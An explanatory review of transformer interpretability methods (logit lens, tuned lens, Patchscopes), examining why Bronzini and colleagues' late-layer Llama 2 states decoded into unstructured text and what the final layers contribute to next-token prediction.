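# Why late-layer states in large language models decode into unstructured text, and whether attention to in-context examples explains it

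## How does a language model build its output layer by layer, and how can a hidden state be read?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one small piece at a time. Nearly all such models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer represents text as long lists of numbers, which it revises in a series of steps called layers. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside such networks, want to know what these numbers represent. One of their methods copies a list of numbers from one run of the model into a second run, whose prompt gets the model to describe the list in words. *Unveiling LLMs* (Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to a model that was checking factual claims. Numbers from the middle layers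 often yielded relevant facts, while numbers from the last layers yielded unstructured text. Explaining this difference requires some knowledge of what the layers do and what each method of reading them assumes.

### From tokens to a prediction

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then replaces each token with a vector called an embedding. In GPT-3, this vector has 12,288 entries and passes through 96 layers (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*). Each layer produces an updated vector, called the hidden state, for each token position.

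A layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from other positions in the text. The other block, a small feed-forward network known as the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out the arithmetic for the version now in general use. Let h(l) be the hidden state at some position after l layers, with h(0) the embedding. Then

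h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)

where a(l) = Attention(Norm(h(l))) and m(l) = MLP(Norm(h(l) + a(l))). Norm rescales a vector to a standard size. Each block works from a normalised copy of the state, and the model adds the block's output to the original, which keeps whatever size it had. (Vaswani and colleagues normalised the sum itself after each block. Modern models normalise before the block, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, note.)

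Since every step is an addition, the state at any depth is the embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel, because any later layer can use the information an earlier one added. That information stays in the sum until a later layer cancels it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this. The sum also tends to get longer as a vector with depth. An update of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one, so late layers have to add more to change the state's direction by the same amount.

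After the last layer, L, the model turns the state into a prediction:

softmax(W_U Norm(h(L)))

The unembedding matrix W_U gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so the resulting probabilities are positive and sum to one. Three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 would get probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs again. Only this output step uses h(L), whereas a middle-layer state feeds into all the layers above it, at its own position and at later ones.

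### Attention

Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions. It works through many units in parallel, the attention heads. For each token, a head multiplies the normalised state by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The usual gloss is that the query encodes what a position is looking for, the key what a position has to offer, and the value what it hands over if chosen. For position i, the head takes the dot product of its query with the key of every position j up to and including i, and converts the results into weights:

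weight(i, j) = softmax over j ≤ i of (query(i) · key(j) / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in each query or key vector. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without the division by √d, vectors with many entries would give dot products so large that the softmax would saturate and training would stall. The head then adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight, and another matrix converts the total into an update to the residual stream. With the queries, keys and values for all positions stacked into the matrices Q, K and V, the weighted sums are softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, the formula from the 2017 paper. Later tokens get zero weight, because otherwise the model could see the tokens it is being trained to predict.

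Two properties of these weights matter for claims that attention has "shifted". First, the weights of one head at one position sum to one, so more weight on an example in the prompt means less on something else. Second, a weight shows where a head draws from but not how much that position contributes to the head's output. Elhage and colleagues show that where a head attends is separable from what it carries over. A token with a weight of 0.8 and a tiny value vector may contribute less than a token with a weight of 0.1 and a large one, so Ferrando and colleagues warn against inferring contributions from the weights alone.

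### Examples in the prompt

A user can show a model a task by putting worked examples in the prompt, as in this one with two:

bread → pain; milk → lait; house →

A capable model continues with "maison". Brown and colleagues call this few-shot prompting, where the prompt gives K examples of a context with its completion, then one last context for the model to complete. They call a prompt with a single example one-shot, and a prompt with only an instruction zero-shot. For GPT-3 they typically set K between 10 and 100, as many examples as fit in its 2,048-token window. GPT-3's score on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA rose from 64.3% with no examples to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many.

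The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the examples can influence the answer only through attention heads at later positions, which read from the examples' positions. Few-shot prompting therefore requires attention to the in-context examples, and this attention alone doesn't indicate a problem. But the examples supply specific content as well as a format. A model that copies "lait" from the prompt above, instead of using only the pattern of translating into French, will give a French word, but for the wrong English word.

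### Probes and lenses

The oldest common method for reading a hidden state is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states. To find out whether a layer encodes sentiment, they run many positive and negative sentences through the model, save the states at that layer, train a classifier (usually a linear one) to separate the two groups, and test it on new sentences. High accuracy means that the state contains the information, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also have learned the task on its own, so some researchers run a control with randomised data.

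Probes show that a hidden state can hold much more information than the model's answer reveals. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) gave three vision-language models an image and a yes-or-no question about one object in it. Linear probes on the best-performing layer recovered nearly every attribute of the scene with near-perfect accuracy, including the colours and number of objects that the question never mentioned. The main exception was the position of the target object. But a probe needs labelled data and can only return answers from a list fixed in advance.

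The logit lens needs no training. It takes the model's output step and applies it early:

softmax(W_U Norm(h(l)))

The logit lens gives a ranking of next tokens for any layer l. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, describe the method as setting all the remaining updates to zero. The full model applies the output step to h(l) plus everything the later layers add, while the lens applies it to h(l) alone. At the last layer there are no further updates, so the lens returns exactly the model's own prediction. A late state that produces nonsense in some other readout can therefore still be readable through the logit lens as a prediction of the next token.

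According to Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, the logit lens works only if a concept in the middle of the network already lies along the direction it will have at the output. This is a strong assumption, because it requires all layers to share one coordinate system. Each layer adds to the state it receives, so the state carries over unchanged unless a layer alters it. This favours a shared system, but nothing in the architecture enforces one, and only the last layers have to fit W_U. In practice the assumption holds in some models and fails badly in others. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and a small version of OPT, two openly released models, the lens's top token in more than half the layers was often the input token itself rather than a plausible continuation. In GPT-Neo-2.7B the lens also systematically favoured some words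 over others. Averaged over many texts, its distribution differed from the model's final one by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. On the same measure, a small Pythia model differs from one about 75 times its size by 0.0068 bits.

Their remedy, the tuned lens, adds a learned correction before the same output step. For each layer, it applies the logit lens to A h(l) + b, where the matrix A and offset b are trained to bring the resulting distribution as close as possible to the model's final one. This removed most of the bias and gave much better predictions at every depth. However, the tuned lens estimates what a state will become after further processing, whereas the logit lens measures how close the state already is to something the output step can use. *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) kept to the logit lens for this reason. Another 2026 method,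 the Jacobian lens or J-lens, replaces the learned correction with the average effect that the layer has on the final one. All of these lenses return a list of single tokens, so none of them can answer a query in a sentence.

### Patchscopes

To read a hidden state, researchers use the model's own ability to write. The underlying technique is activation patching, which replaces a hidden state in one run with a state from another run. Researchers usually use it to find where in the network a piece of information is located. Curth and colleagues, for instance, changed one family relation in a short story so that the model's answer changed, then copied the original state back in at a single position and layer to see whether the original answer returned.

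*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) uses patching to translate a hidden state into words. The method takes the state from one run, the source run, and inserts it into a second run, the decoding run, whose prompt is designed to draw out a description. In one experiment, the source run processes an ordinary passage that mentions the United States, and the researchers inspect the state at the token "States".

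| Setting | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Prompt of the decoding run | "The largest city in x" |
| Position that receives the state | the placeholder token "x" |
| Mapping applied to the state first | none; the vector goes in unchanged |
| Model for the decoding run | the same model, GPT-J |
| Decoding layer | each layer in turn |

The decoding run starts normally, with "x" as an ordinary letter. At the decoding layer, the researchers replace the state at "x" with the state from "States", and the remaining layers continue as usual. The decoding succeeds if "New York City" appears within the next 20 tokens.

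Across twelve such tasks, the Patchscope clearly beat trained probes on six and clearly lost on one. It scored 47.8% at naming a company's chief executive, compared with the probe's 5.0%. The comparison slightly favors the Patchscope because its answer counted as correct if any decoding layer produced it anywhere in those 20 tokens, while the probe had one guess. The probe also often had very few examples to learn from, although the Patchscope used no training data.

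A successful decoding does not prove that the state itself contained the decoded information. The state at "States" may only identify the country, with the layers of the decoding run supplying the city, New York, from the model's general knowledge. Ghandeharioun and colleagues say that their method reveals what the model can decode from a state with the help of the computation that follows. Similarly, if a state decodes into nonsense, the state may lack the information, or the decoding run may have been unable to use it.

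### Two meanings of "late layer"

A Patchscope involves two runs, so "late layer" is ambiguous. The source layer is the layer of the source run from which the state is copied. If it is late, the state has already been through nearly all of the model's processing. The decoding layer is the layer of the decoding run at which the state is inserted. If it is late, few layers remain to process the state. The logit lens is a Patchscope that takes a state from any source layer and always inserts it at the last decoding layer.

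Experiments differ in whether they vary the source layer, the layer where the state is inserted, or both. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried every combination in the "largest city" experiment. In another experiment, which traced how a model works out who "Diana, Princess of Wales" is, they inserted each state at the same depth it came from, so an effect of depth could be due to either layer. Bronzini and colleagues varied only the source layer. They took states from every layer of the source run and always inserted them at the input embedding of the decoding run, in place of an "x", so even states from late source layers went through the whole decoding run.

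The late layers of the decoding run process every inserted state, whether it came from a middle or a late layer of the source run. What those layers ordinarily do with the in-context examples therefore cannot by itself explain why only the late states decode badly. If attention is the cause, either inserting a late state changes how the decoding run uses its examples, or attention in the source run, whose prompt also contained an example, changed the state before it was copied.

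## What came out when late-layer states were decoded with a few-shot prompt?

Bronzini and colleagues posted the first version of their paper in April 2024. They wanted to know which facts a model draws on when it judges whether a claim is true, and how those facts change from layer to layer. They posted a revised version in August and presented the work that October at the Conference on Language Modeling in Philadelphia. Both versions give the same figures for the late layers but word the explanation differently.

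### The set-up

The source run used the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, an openly released model with 32 layers. In the prompt, the model plays a fact-checking journalist who must label a claim true or false, then list supporting facts in logical notation. For the claim that Edgar Allan Poe wrote *Hamlet*, a good answer would give the label "false" and include AuthorOf(Hamlet, William Shakespeare) among the facts. The prompt contains one worked example, about George W. Bush winning a presidential election, followed by the claim to be checked.

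The decoding prompt has a shorter instruction and three examples: Berlin is the capital of Germany (true), Edgar Allan Poe wrote *Hamlet* (false), and The Beatles were a rock band from England (true). Each example is a complete chat exchange in which a user states the claim and the assistant replies with a label and facts. A new user message containing only the letter "x" follows the Beatles example. The claim from the source run is not in this prompt, so the model can write about it only by using the state inserted at "x".

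A claim has many tokens, and "x" has room for one vector. Bronzini and colleagues therefore add up the hidden states of selected tokens. For source layer l the inserted vector is

s(l) = Σ w(i) h(i, l)

where i runs over the tokens of the claim, h(i, l) is the hidden state of token i after layer l, and w(i) is 1 for the last token of each noun and verb and 0 for every other token. They chose last tokens because Kevin Meng and colleagues had found in 2022 that a model forms its representation of an entity at the last token of the name. In "Bojack Horseman's creator is also American", a claim about an animated television series, Llama 2 splits both parts of the name into fragments. The sum includes the states at "jack" and "eman" and leaves out the fragments before them. Since the formula adds the states without averaging them, a claim with more nouns and verbs will usually give a longer vector.

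s(l) replaces the input embedding of "x", whichever layer it comes from. A late state therefore enters the network where the model normally receives only embeddings, and this alone could cause problems.

The claims came from two public datasets, FEVER (general factual claims) and CLIMATE-FEVER (real-world claims about climate change). Bronzini and colleagues dropped claims that the datasets mark as unverifiable and claims with fewer than 35 or more than 120 characters. They then sampled 1,000 claims from FEVER (726 true) and 400 from CLIMATE-FEVER (274 true).

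The decoded facts come from Llama 2, which often reached the wrong verdict in the source run. It labelled 58.1% of the FEVER claims correctly, while answering "true" every time would have scored 72.6%. It fell below that baseline because it accepted only 45.6% of the true claims. On CLIMATE-FEVER, it labelled 71.0% correctly.

### How often the output kept its format

Bronzini and colleagues call an output valid if it has the requested structure, even if it is full of false or irrelevant facts. They judged relevance by reading the outputs because they had no reference list of the facts a state should yield.

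| Source layers | What the decoding run produced |
|---|---|
| 0 (the embeddings) | over 90% unstructured |
| 1–3 | valid in 40% of cases, mostly about single words |
| 4 | valid in 75% of cases, on the general subject of the claim |
| 5–21 | detailed facts about the people and things in the claim |
| 27–32 | over 90% unstructured |

Bronzini and colleagues give no percentage for layers 5 to 21, and layers 22 to 26 belong to no single group. To form the groups, they used more than five hundred FEVER claims of medium length. They turned each structured output into a graph of entities and relations, measured how similar each layer's graph was to the previous layer's, and clustered layers with similar values. An unstructured output produces no graph, so the grouping of layers 27 to 32 presumably rests on the few late outputs that kept their format.

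Layer 0 vectors, which are sums of plain embeddings that no layer has processed, decode about as badly as states from the end of the network. An explanation based only on what happens late in the source run would therefore not account for the poor decoding at layer 0.

The decoded labels give a further reason for caution, even about the layers that seem to work, because they are weak evidence of the verdict the model reached. When the model labelled a FEVER claim "true" in the source run, an average of 54% of the layers decoded to the same label. When it labelled a claim "false", only 14% did. On CLIMATE-FEVER the figures were 49% and 10%. In the first version of the paper, Bronzini and colleagues also took the most frequent label across all layers as a verdict, and by that measure they recovered 9.5% of the false FEVER claims and 2.4% of the false climate claims. The revision omits this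 measure. Two of the three examples in the decoding prompt have the label "true", including the one right before "x", so the examples may have influenced the label even where the facts came from the inserted state.

### One claim, layer by layer

Bronzini and colleagues print the outputs at every layer for three claims. The most instructive claim is "Robin was murdered by the Joker in a 1989 book", about characters from the Batman comics.

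| Source layer | Output | Requested format? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | an apology for being unable to provide a book called "robin" | no |
| 1 | a passage on how The Beatles formed in Liverpool | no |
| 2 | a refusal to invent a character called "Inbon" | no |
| 3 | Robin is a person and a superhero linked to Batman | yes |
| 4 | a refusal to write an offensive joke or meme | no |
| 5–8 | the Joker is a villain and a criminal; *The Killing Joke* is a comic book | yes |
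| 9–14 | the Joker is a character, killed by Batman | yes |
| 15–17 | Batman is a character, killed by the Joker | yes |
| 18–19 | Robin is a character in the Batman comics, whose real name is Dick Grayson | yes |
| 20 | The Beatles are a rock band from Liverpool, England | yes |
| 21–31 | loose text about The Beatles | no |
| 32 | a request to explain a stray piece of punctuation | no |

The middle layers yield knowledge about the entities in a claim. Between layers 5 and 19, the output is clearly about the right comic, but it never states the actual claim, that the Joker killed Robin. Instead, Batman appears as the killer from layer 9 and as the victim from layer 15. This is perhaps unsurprising, because a sum of vectors has no word order. In the decoding run, the model received something like "Robin, Joker, murder, book" and had to fill in the relations.

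The output changes abruptly at layer 20, from text about Robin to a word-for-word copy of the facts in the Beatles example, in perfect format. At layer 21 the output also loses the format, and the model writes a passage that begins by offering "a more accurate answer" about The Beatles. From there to layer 31 it mostly produces a single line, "Here are some correct statements about The Beatles:".

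At layer 32 the output no longer mentions even The Beatles. It reads "I'm not sure I understand what you are saying with", followed by an opening bracket in quotation marks. In most other late-state outputs that end this way, the quotation marks contain a bracket and a slash. These are the first characters of the marker that closes a user's message in Llama 2's chat template, and this marker comes right after "x" in the decoding prompt. Apparently the inserted state contributed so little that the model responded to the marker as if it were the user's message.

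### Different failures under one name

"Unstructured output" describes the format of the late outputs. They also differ in where their subject matter comes from, and this varies independently of format.

| Kind of output | Requested format? | Source of the subject matter | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong but similar entity | yes | close to the claim | Empress Theodora in place of Empress Matilda |
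| Copied example | yes | the decoding prompt | the Beatles facts at layer 20 |
| Loose text about an example | no | the decoding prompt | the Beatles text at layers 21–31 |
| Loose text about the claim | no | the claim | a description of the series *BoJack Horseman* |
| Stock reply | no | neither | the request to explain a bracket |

Example leakage and unstructured output therefore overlap but are not the same. The copied Beatles facts are clearly leakage, yet they count as valid outputs. The stock reply fails on format but takes nothing from the examples. Bronzini and colleagues report that the late outputs "often" contain nonsense or references to The Beatles but don't say how many contain each, so readers can't tell whether leakage accounts for most of the failures above layer 26 or only a small part of them.

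The other two printed claims suggest that it varies a good deal. For "Empress Matilda moved to Germany as a child", the states from layers 7 to 19 decode into facts about Matilda, a twelfth-century English princess. From layer 20 to layer 23, the facts are about Theodora, a Byzantine empress who lived about six hundred years earlier. The states from layer 24 to the end produce only the stock reply, and the Beatles don't appear at any layer. For the Bojack Horseman claim, facts about the series continue to layer 21. The numeral "1" follows for two layers, then an introductory line about "some additional facts", then the stock reply from layer 28.

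The three claims are about unrelated subjects, and their middle layers decode into quite different facts, yet all three end in nearly the same sentence. Whatever distinguishes an empress from a cartoon horse in these late states no longer affects the decoded text. The outputs alone cannot show whether the information is gone or merely unusable.

Bronzini and colleagues also compared three choices of tokens to sum for the Bojack Horseman claim: every token in the claim, every token of the nouns and verbs, and only the last token of each noun and verb. Including or excluding words like "is" and "also" greatly changed what the middle states decoded into but made almost no difference at the end. With every token included, the facts at many layers concern other people and series, such as Homer Simpson or the television version of *Hannibal*. With only the last tokens, they concern *BoJack Horseman*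 from about layer 6 onward. But all three versions lose their format at layer 21 or 22 and give the stock reply from layer 28.

This comparison also includes a second run of the standard method on the same claim, and its late outputs differ from those of the first. At layer 22 the output is loose text about *BoJack Horseman* and its creator, where the first run gave "1". At layer 23 it describes a video game named after The Beatles, and the next two layers give text about the band. Bronzini and colleagues do not comment on the difference. Random sampling among likely tokens or a small change in the software would produce it. Either way, whether The Beatles appear for a given claim and layer depends partly on chance, and one printed output per layer is weak evidence for any fine-grained pattern.

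Bronzini and colleagues put the start of the decline at layer 24 for the empress, 22 for the television series and 20 for the comic. They suggest that broader subjects take longer because an empress's life offers more facts to process than one event in a comic book. But they apply two standards. At layer 20, the Robin and Matilda outputs both keep their format but lose their subject, Matilda's to Theodora, and only Robin's is counted as decline. If decline means the first unstructured output, the layers are 24, 22 and 21, and the suggested order holds. If it means the first output about something other than the claim's own subject, they are 20, 22 and 20, and it does not. Bronzini and colleagues take the facts about Theodora to support their account, as a sign that the model was still processing a broad subject, but those facts could as easily be the first sign of failure.

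### Other models fail in other ways

For the Robin claim alone, Bronzini and colleagues repeated the procedure with three more models: Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B, and Falcon-7B, which is from a different family developed by the Technology Innovation Institute.

| Model | Layers in the model | Last layer with facts about the comic | Output from later states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 19 | Beatles facts, Beatles text, stock reply |
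| Llama-2-13B | 40 | 23 | "This statement is true." |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 22 | replies that the user gave no claim |
| Falcon-7B | 32 | 17 | facts about Rafael Nadal and New York, then repetition |

All four models stop yielding facts about the comic between 53% and 69% of the way through the network. The decline is therefore not specific to one model, but a single claim per model is too little to show how regular it is.

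The text that replaces the facts varies a lot. Llama-2-13B produces "This statement is true." for a dozen layers, and then an invitation to send the next question. "This statement is true." is the kind of verdict the prompt asks for, but it contains no facts and doesn't mention The Beatles. At layer 24 of Llama-3-8B, the output has lost its format but still mentions the Joker and his catchphrase, so the format disappeared before the subject. With Llama-2-7B and the same claim, the subject disappeared first. Around layer 27, the Llama 3 output refers to having already verified the statement about The Beatles. The layers after that produce a reply that the user doesn't seem to have provided a claim to check.

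These replies suggest a fairly mundane explanation for the Beatles text. The decoding prompt presents its examples as earlier turns of a conversation, so a chat model given a message with no usable content could naturally either ask what the user meant or return to the last topic, which was The Beatles. The Llama-2-7B passage that offers "a more accurate answer" about the band reads like a follow-up to the previous turn. Leakage and the stock reply would then both be responses to an apparently empty message. Bronzini and colleagues did not test this, for instance by reordering the examples or inserting a vector with no content.

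Falcon-7B fits neither description, because its outputs from layer 18 are well-formed statements about the tennis player Rafael Nadal, and from layer 21 about New York, which is wrongly given as the capital of the United States. Neither name occurs in the decoding prompt or in the claim. The format breaks down only at the very end, into a string of symbols with the words "New Yorker" repeated. Judged by format alone, most of Falcon's late layers would pass. However, the New York statements use the same relations as the prompt's Berlin example (IsCity, CountryOf and CapitalOf), with a different city filled in. If this is leakage, the pattern leaked without the content, and it came from the first example in the prompt, not the last.

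### What Bronzini and colleagues proposed

Bronzini and colleagues discuss the attention hypothesis in a few tentative sentences. The references to The Beatles lead them "to speculate that the model's attention may have shifted towards the in-context examples". They add that this "seems supported" by the model's attention weights, in which they see a "slight concentration" on parts of the examples in the final layers. In the paper's first version, they based the speculation on both the nonsense and the Beatles references. The revision bases it only on the references, which is more defensible because a shift of attention toward the examples doesn't obviously explain why a model would write about a stray bracket. The revision also changed "example contamination" to "example leakage".

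The paper offers "two speculative hypotheses" for the cause of such a shift. One is that the shift "may originate from the limited amount of factual knowledge" in the late states. The other is that a "store-and-seek pattern" might influence this lack of knowledge. The August version refers to the pattern as previously mentioned, but that mention was in the April version's abstract and was removed in the revision. The term probably refers to a process the paper describes in the middle layers, where the model gathers enough facts about one entity and then moves on to another. The Robin outputs, for example, go from the Joker to Robin at layer 18. On this reading, the process ends when nothing is left to look up, and the late states contain few facts.

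On this reading, the two suggestions are steps in one explanation. The search for facts finishes, so the late states hold little factual content, and the model attends to the examples because it has nothing else to use. The explanation then depends mainly on the claim that late states are poor in facts. Someone who thinks the states have simply lost their content would largely agree with Bronzini and colleagues.

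Their explanation of early layers fits this reading. For the claim "Renewable energy investment kills jobs", the state from layer 3 already decodes into facts about The Beatles, and they suggest that leakage may occur whenever a state lacks factual knowledge. The passage about The Beatles at layer 1 of the Robin claim would be another instance. Missing content can explain the leakage in both early and late layers, while an account that depends on something special about attention in the last layers can't explain the early cases.

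The hypothesis also does not specify whether attention shifts in the source run or the decoding run. In the Beatles text, the topic must have reached the output through attention in the decoding run, because the Beatles appear only in the decoding prompt. The source prompt's single example is about George W. Bush, who appears in none of the printed late outputs. Attention in the source run could still have altered the state beforehand.

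### Later work

The experiment would not be hard to repeat, because Bronzini and colleagues released their code as a Python package, *Latent-Explorer* on PyPI, which works with a range of instruction-tuned models and runs on a single data-centre graphics card. But as of December 2026, no replication of the late-layer result on later models appears to have been published, and Llama 3, from April 2024, remains the newest model with printed outputs.

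The closest thing to a follow-up is Kimura and Ozaki's *Analysis of LLM Reasoning Processes for Logical Tasks using Latent-Explorer*, which applied the package to 60 logic problems. It used the same 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model but described the inserted vector as a weighted average instead of a sum. On average, the correct conclusion appeared and remained from layer 20 on multiple-choice problems and from layer 12 on simpler rule-based problems. But the layer-by-layer results stop at layer 24 of 32, and the example graphs are marked "synthetic", so the study provides no evidence about layers 27 to 32.

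The original group has since switched methods. In *Hyperdimensional Probe*, Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025) train a small network to translate hidden states into combinations of known concepts, partly because they consider lenses and patching too closely tied to the model's output vocabulary. Their research questions cover which concepts a model represents as it completes analogies and answers questions, but not why late states decoded so badly in 2024.

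## What do the final layers do to the next-token distribution in an ordinary run?

In an ordinary run, Llama 2 produces coherent text from states that have passed through all 32 layers, so the trouble with decoding late states must have a more specific cause. The last layers may adapt the state only for choosing the next token. Researchers have examined this by removing layers, reordering them, and reading off the model's prediction at every depth.

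### Four stages

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, damaged eight GPT-2 and Pythia models by deleting one layer or swapping two neighbouring layers. Without retraining, the models' top token still matched the original 72–95% of the time, and swapping did less harm than deleting. The ends of the network were much more fragile than the middle. Deleting the first layer ruined the predictions of every model, and swapping the last two layers did the same in some, though not in GPT-2. The ruined models spread their probability over a great many tokens rather than repeating one fixed word, so their predictions had high entropy. Entropy is −Σ p log p, summed over all tokens, which is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out.

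Lad and colleagues proposed four stages to explain this pattern and looked for signs of them in 16 models from five families, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters.

| Stage | Rough position | What the layers do | Signs of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | first few layers | join fragments into words and names | attention goes mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | up to the middle | work out meaning from context | probes for the sense of an ambiguous word peak, but the logit lens shows no clear prediction yet |
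| Prediction ensembling | from the middle to the last tenth | turn meaning into candidate next tokens | the logit lens approaches the final output |
| Residual sharpening | last tenth | remove what no longer helps the prediction | MLP updates grow and entropy falls |

Most of the evidence for the last two stages comes from individual MLP neurons. An active neuron adds a fixed vector w, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, so the product W_U w gives its direct effect on each token's logit per unit of activation. Prediction neurons strongly raise the logits of a few tokens, and suppression neurons strongly lower the logits of a few. Prediction neurons appear around the middle of the network and are most common about 85% of the way through. After that, their number falls and suppression neurons outnumber them, while the logit lens distribution keeps getting closer to the model's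 final output.

Lad and colleagues also ran blocks of five layers twice. Repeating a block from the second half of the network made the final prediction more confident than in the unmodified model. This fits the idea of sharpening, but repeating whole layers can't show whether the suppression neurons are responsible. The stages are averages over a million tokens and their borders are approximate, so a single token may take a different path. In their abstract for the 2025 NeurIPS conference, Lad and colleagues called the stages a hypothesis.

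### What depends on a late layer

Deleting a layer reveals how much the output depends on it, but not whether other layers build on its work. Csordás and colleagues measured the two separately, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, using ten school-level problems from the mathematics benchmark GSM8K. They ran each prompt normally and recorded the update that every layer made. Then they ran it again without layer s, passing the state on unchanged, and calculated for each later layer l

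‖u(l) − u′(l)‖ / ‖u(l)‖

where u(l) is the layer's update in the normal run and u′(l) its update when layer s is missing. A value of 0 means that layer l does exactly what it would have done anyway, and a value of 1 means that the change is as large as the update itself. They kept the maximum over all positions and prompts, so that a dependence would show up even if it was rare.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model greatly changed what later layers did, while skipping one in the second half had little effect on them but degraded the output about as much. The late layers therefore matter for the prediction, but their corrections to it are largely independent of one another.

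In a variant of the experiment, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only up to a certain position in the text and measured the effect on later positions. Skipping layers in the second half of the network, apart from a few at the very top, had almost no effect, so later positions depend little on what most of these layers compute at earlier ones.

This finding bears directly on the states that Bronzini and colleagues decoded, which came from words inside a claim. In "Robin was murdered by the Joker in a 1989 book", the late layers at "Joker" are refining a guess about the next word, perhaps "in" or a full stop. The rest of the run hardly uses that work. The facts about the Joker that the model needs for its verdict have to reach later positions mostly from earlier layers. A late state at "Joker" may still contain those facts, but the late layers had little reason to keep them in a usable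 form. (Researchers working with the J-lens call the last layers "motor" layers, because they serve the model's immediate output.)

Csordás and colleagues also compared the logit lens at each layer with the model's final output. They used the overlap between the top five tokens and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log(P(t)/Q(t))

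The sum runs over all tokens t and is zero if the distributions P and Q are identical. The divergence starts to drop and the overlap starts to rise near the middle of the network, which is also about where layers stop affecting later positions. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the network mostly refines the probabilities for the current token. They consider this wasteful because most practical uses depend only on the few most likely tokens.

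*Variable-Width Transformers* (Wu, Sieberling and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence against the view that the final layers are wasted. The paper compares models with the same total number of parameters but different layer widths. The best shape was wide at both ends and narrowest three-quarters of the way through. At 2 billion parameters, it predicted text slightly better than a model of constant width (a loss of 2.726 against 2.751) with about 2.5% less computation. Capacity in the final layers therefore seems useful, at least for predicting text, while the layers just before them need less.

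Where the refinement begins depends on the measure. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) applies three measures to the Qwen 2.5 family. In the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on a test of everyday language understanding, layers change from mostly erasing existing features to strengthening them at layer 17. The other two measures use the logit lens to compare each layer's prediction with the final output. The KL divergence falls to half its maximum only at layer 25, and the overlap of the top five tokens passes 30% at layer 26. By the first measure, refinement takes up roughly the second half of the network, but by the two logit-lens measures, most of the convergence on the output happens in the last few layers.

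### When the prediction settles

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used the tuned lens to track the top-ranked token through the layers of four models, including Llama 2 7B. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top token was one of the ten most common in English more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third of the time in the final output. A common word is the safest guess when there is little context. The later layers replaced about 80% of these early guesses.

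On tasks with a fixed set of answers, the valid options reached the top ranks in the first half of the network, and later layers chose among them. Gupta and colleagues confirmed this without a lens. They took the state at the answer position while the model was classifying the sentiment of a sentence, and inserted it at the same layer of a run that was answering a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with A, B, C or D if they did this at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" if they did it at a late one. A late state inserted at its original layer therefore produces the next token from its own run, overriding the new prompt, whereas Bronzini and colleagues inserted their states at the bottom of the network.

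Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, looked for the point at which a model settles on one option. They gave four models 100 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets and used the logit lens to rank the options at every layer. Their "hard decision layer" is where the eventual answer's average rank jumps the most. Every model must have a layer with the largest jump, so the size of the jump is more informative than the layer's existence.

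| Model and dataset | Decision layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy at that layer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, CommonsenseQA | 25 | 26% | 87% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 18 | 24% | 63% | 80% |
| Granite-3.3-2B, CommonsenseQA | 32 | 30% | 56% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SuperGPQA | 23 | 29% | 41% | 32% |

In Qwen, the answer goes from a random guess, which would score 25%, to its final form in one step, and the remaining layers don't improve accuracy. In Llama and Granite, the later layers still correct many answers. The decision layer was mostly the same across datasets, although Llama's moved from layer 18 to layer 23 on SuperGPQA's graduate-level questions.

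Researchers disagree about whether harder problems use more layers. Hu and colleagues found no consistent difference in layer use between everyday language and competition mathematics, and Csordás and colleagues found none between easier and harder mathematics problems. Curth and colleagues controlled difficulty more tightly, using stories that required the model to combine two to ten family relations into a one-word answer. In some of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B, answers emerged several layers earlier for easy stories than for hard ones. Smaller models showed little difference. Curth and colleagues suspect that Hu and colleagues missed the effect by averaging over many tokens.

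Bronzini and colleagues suggest that a model uses more layers to process a broad subject than a narrow one, which is an adaptive-depth claim of this kind. These studies are consistent with the claim but give it little support, and none of them compares broad subjects with narrow ones.

### How far to trust the lens

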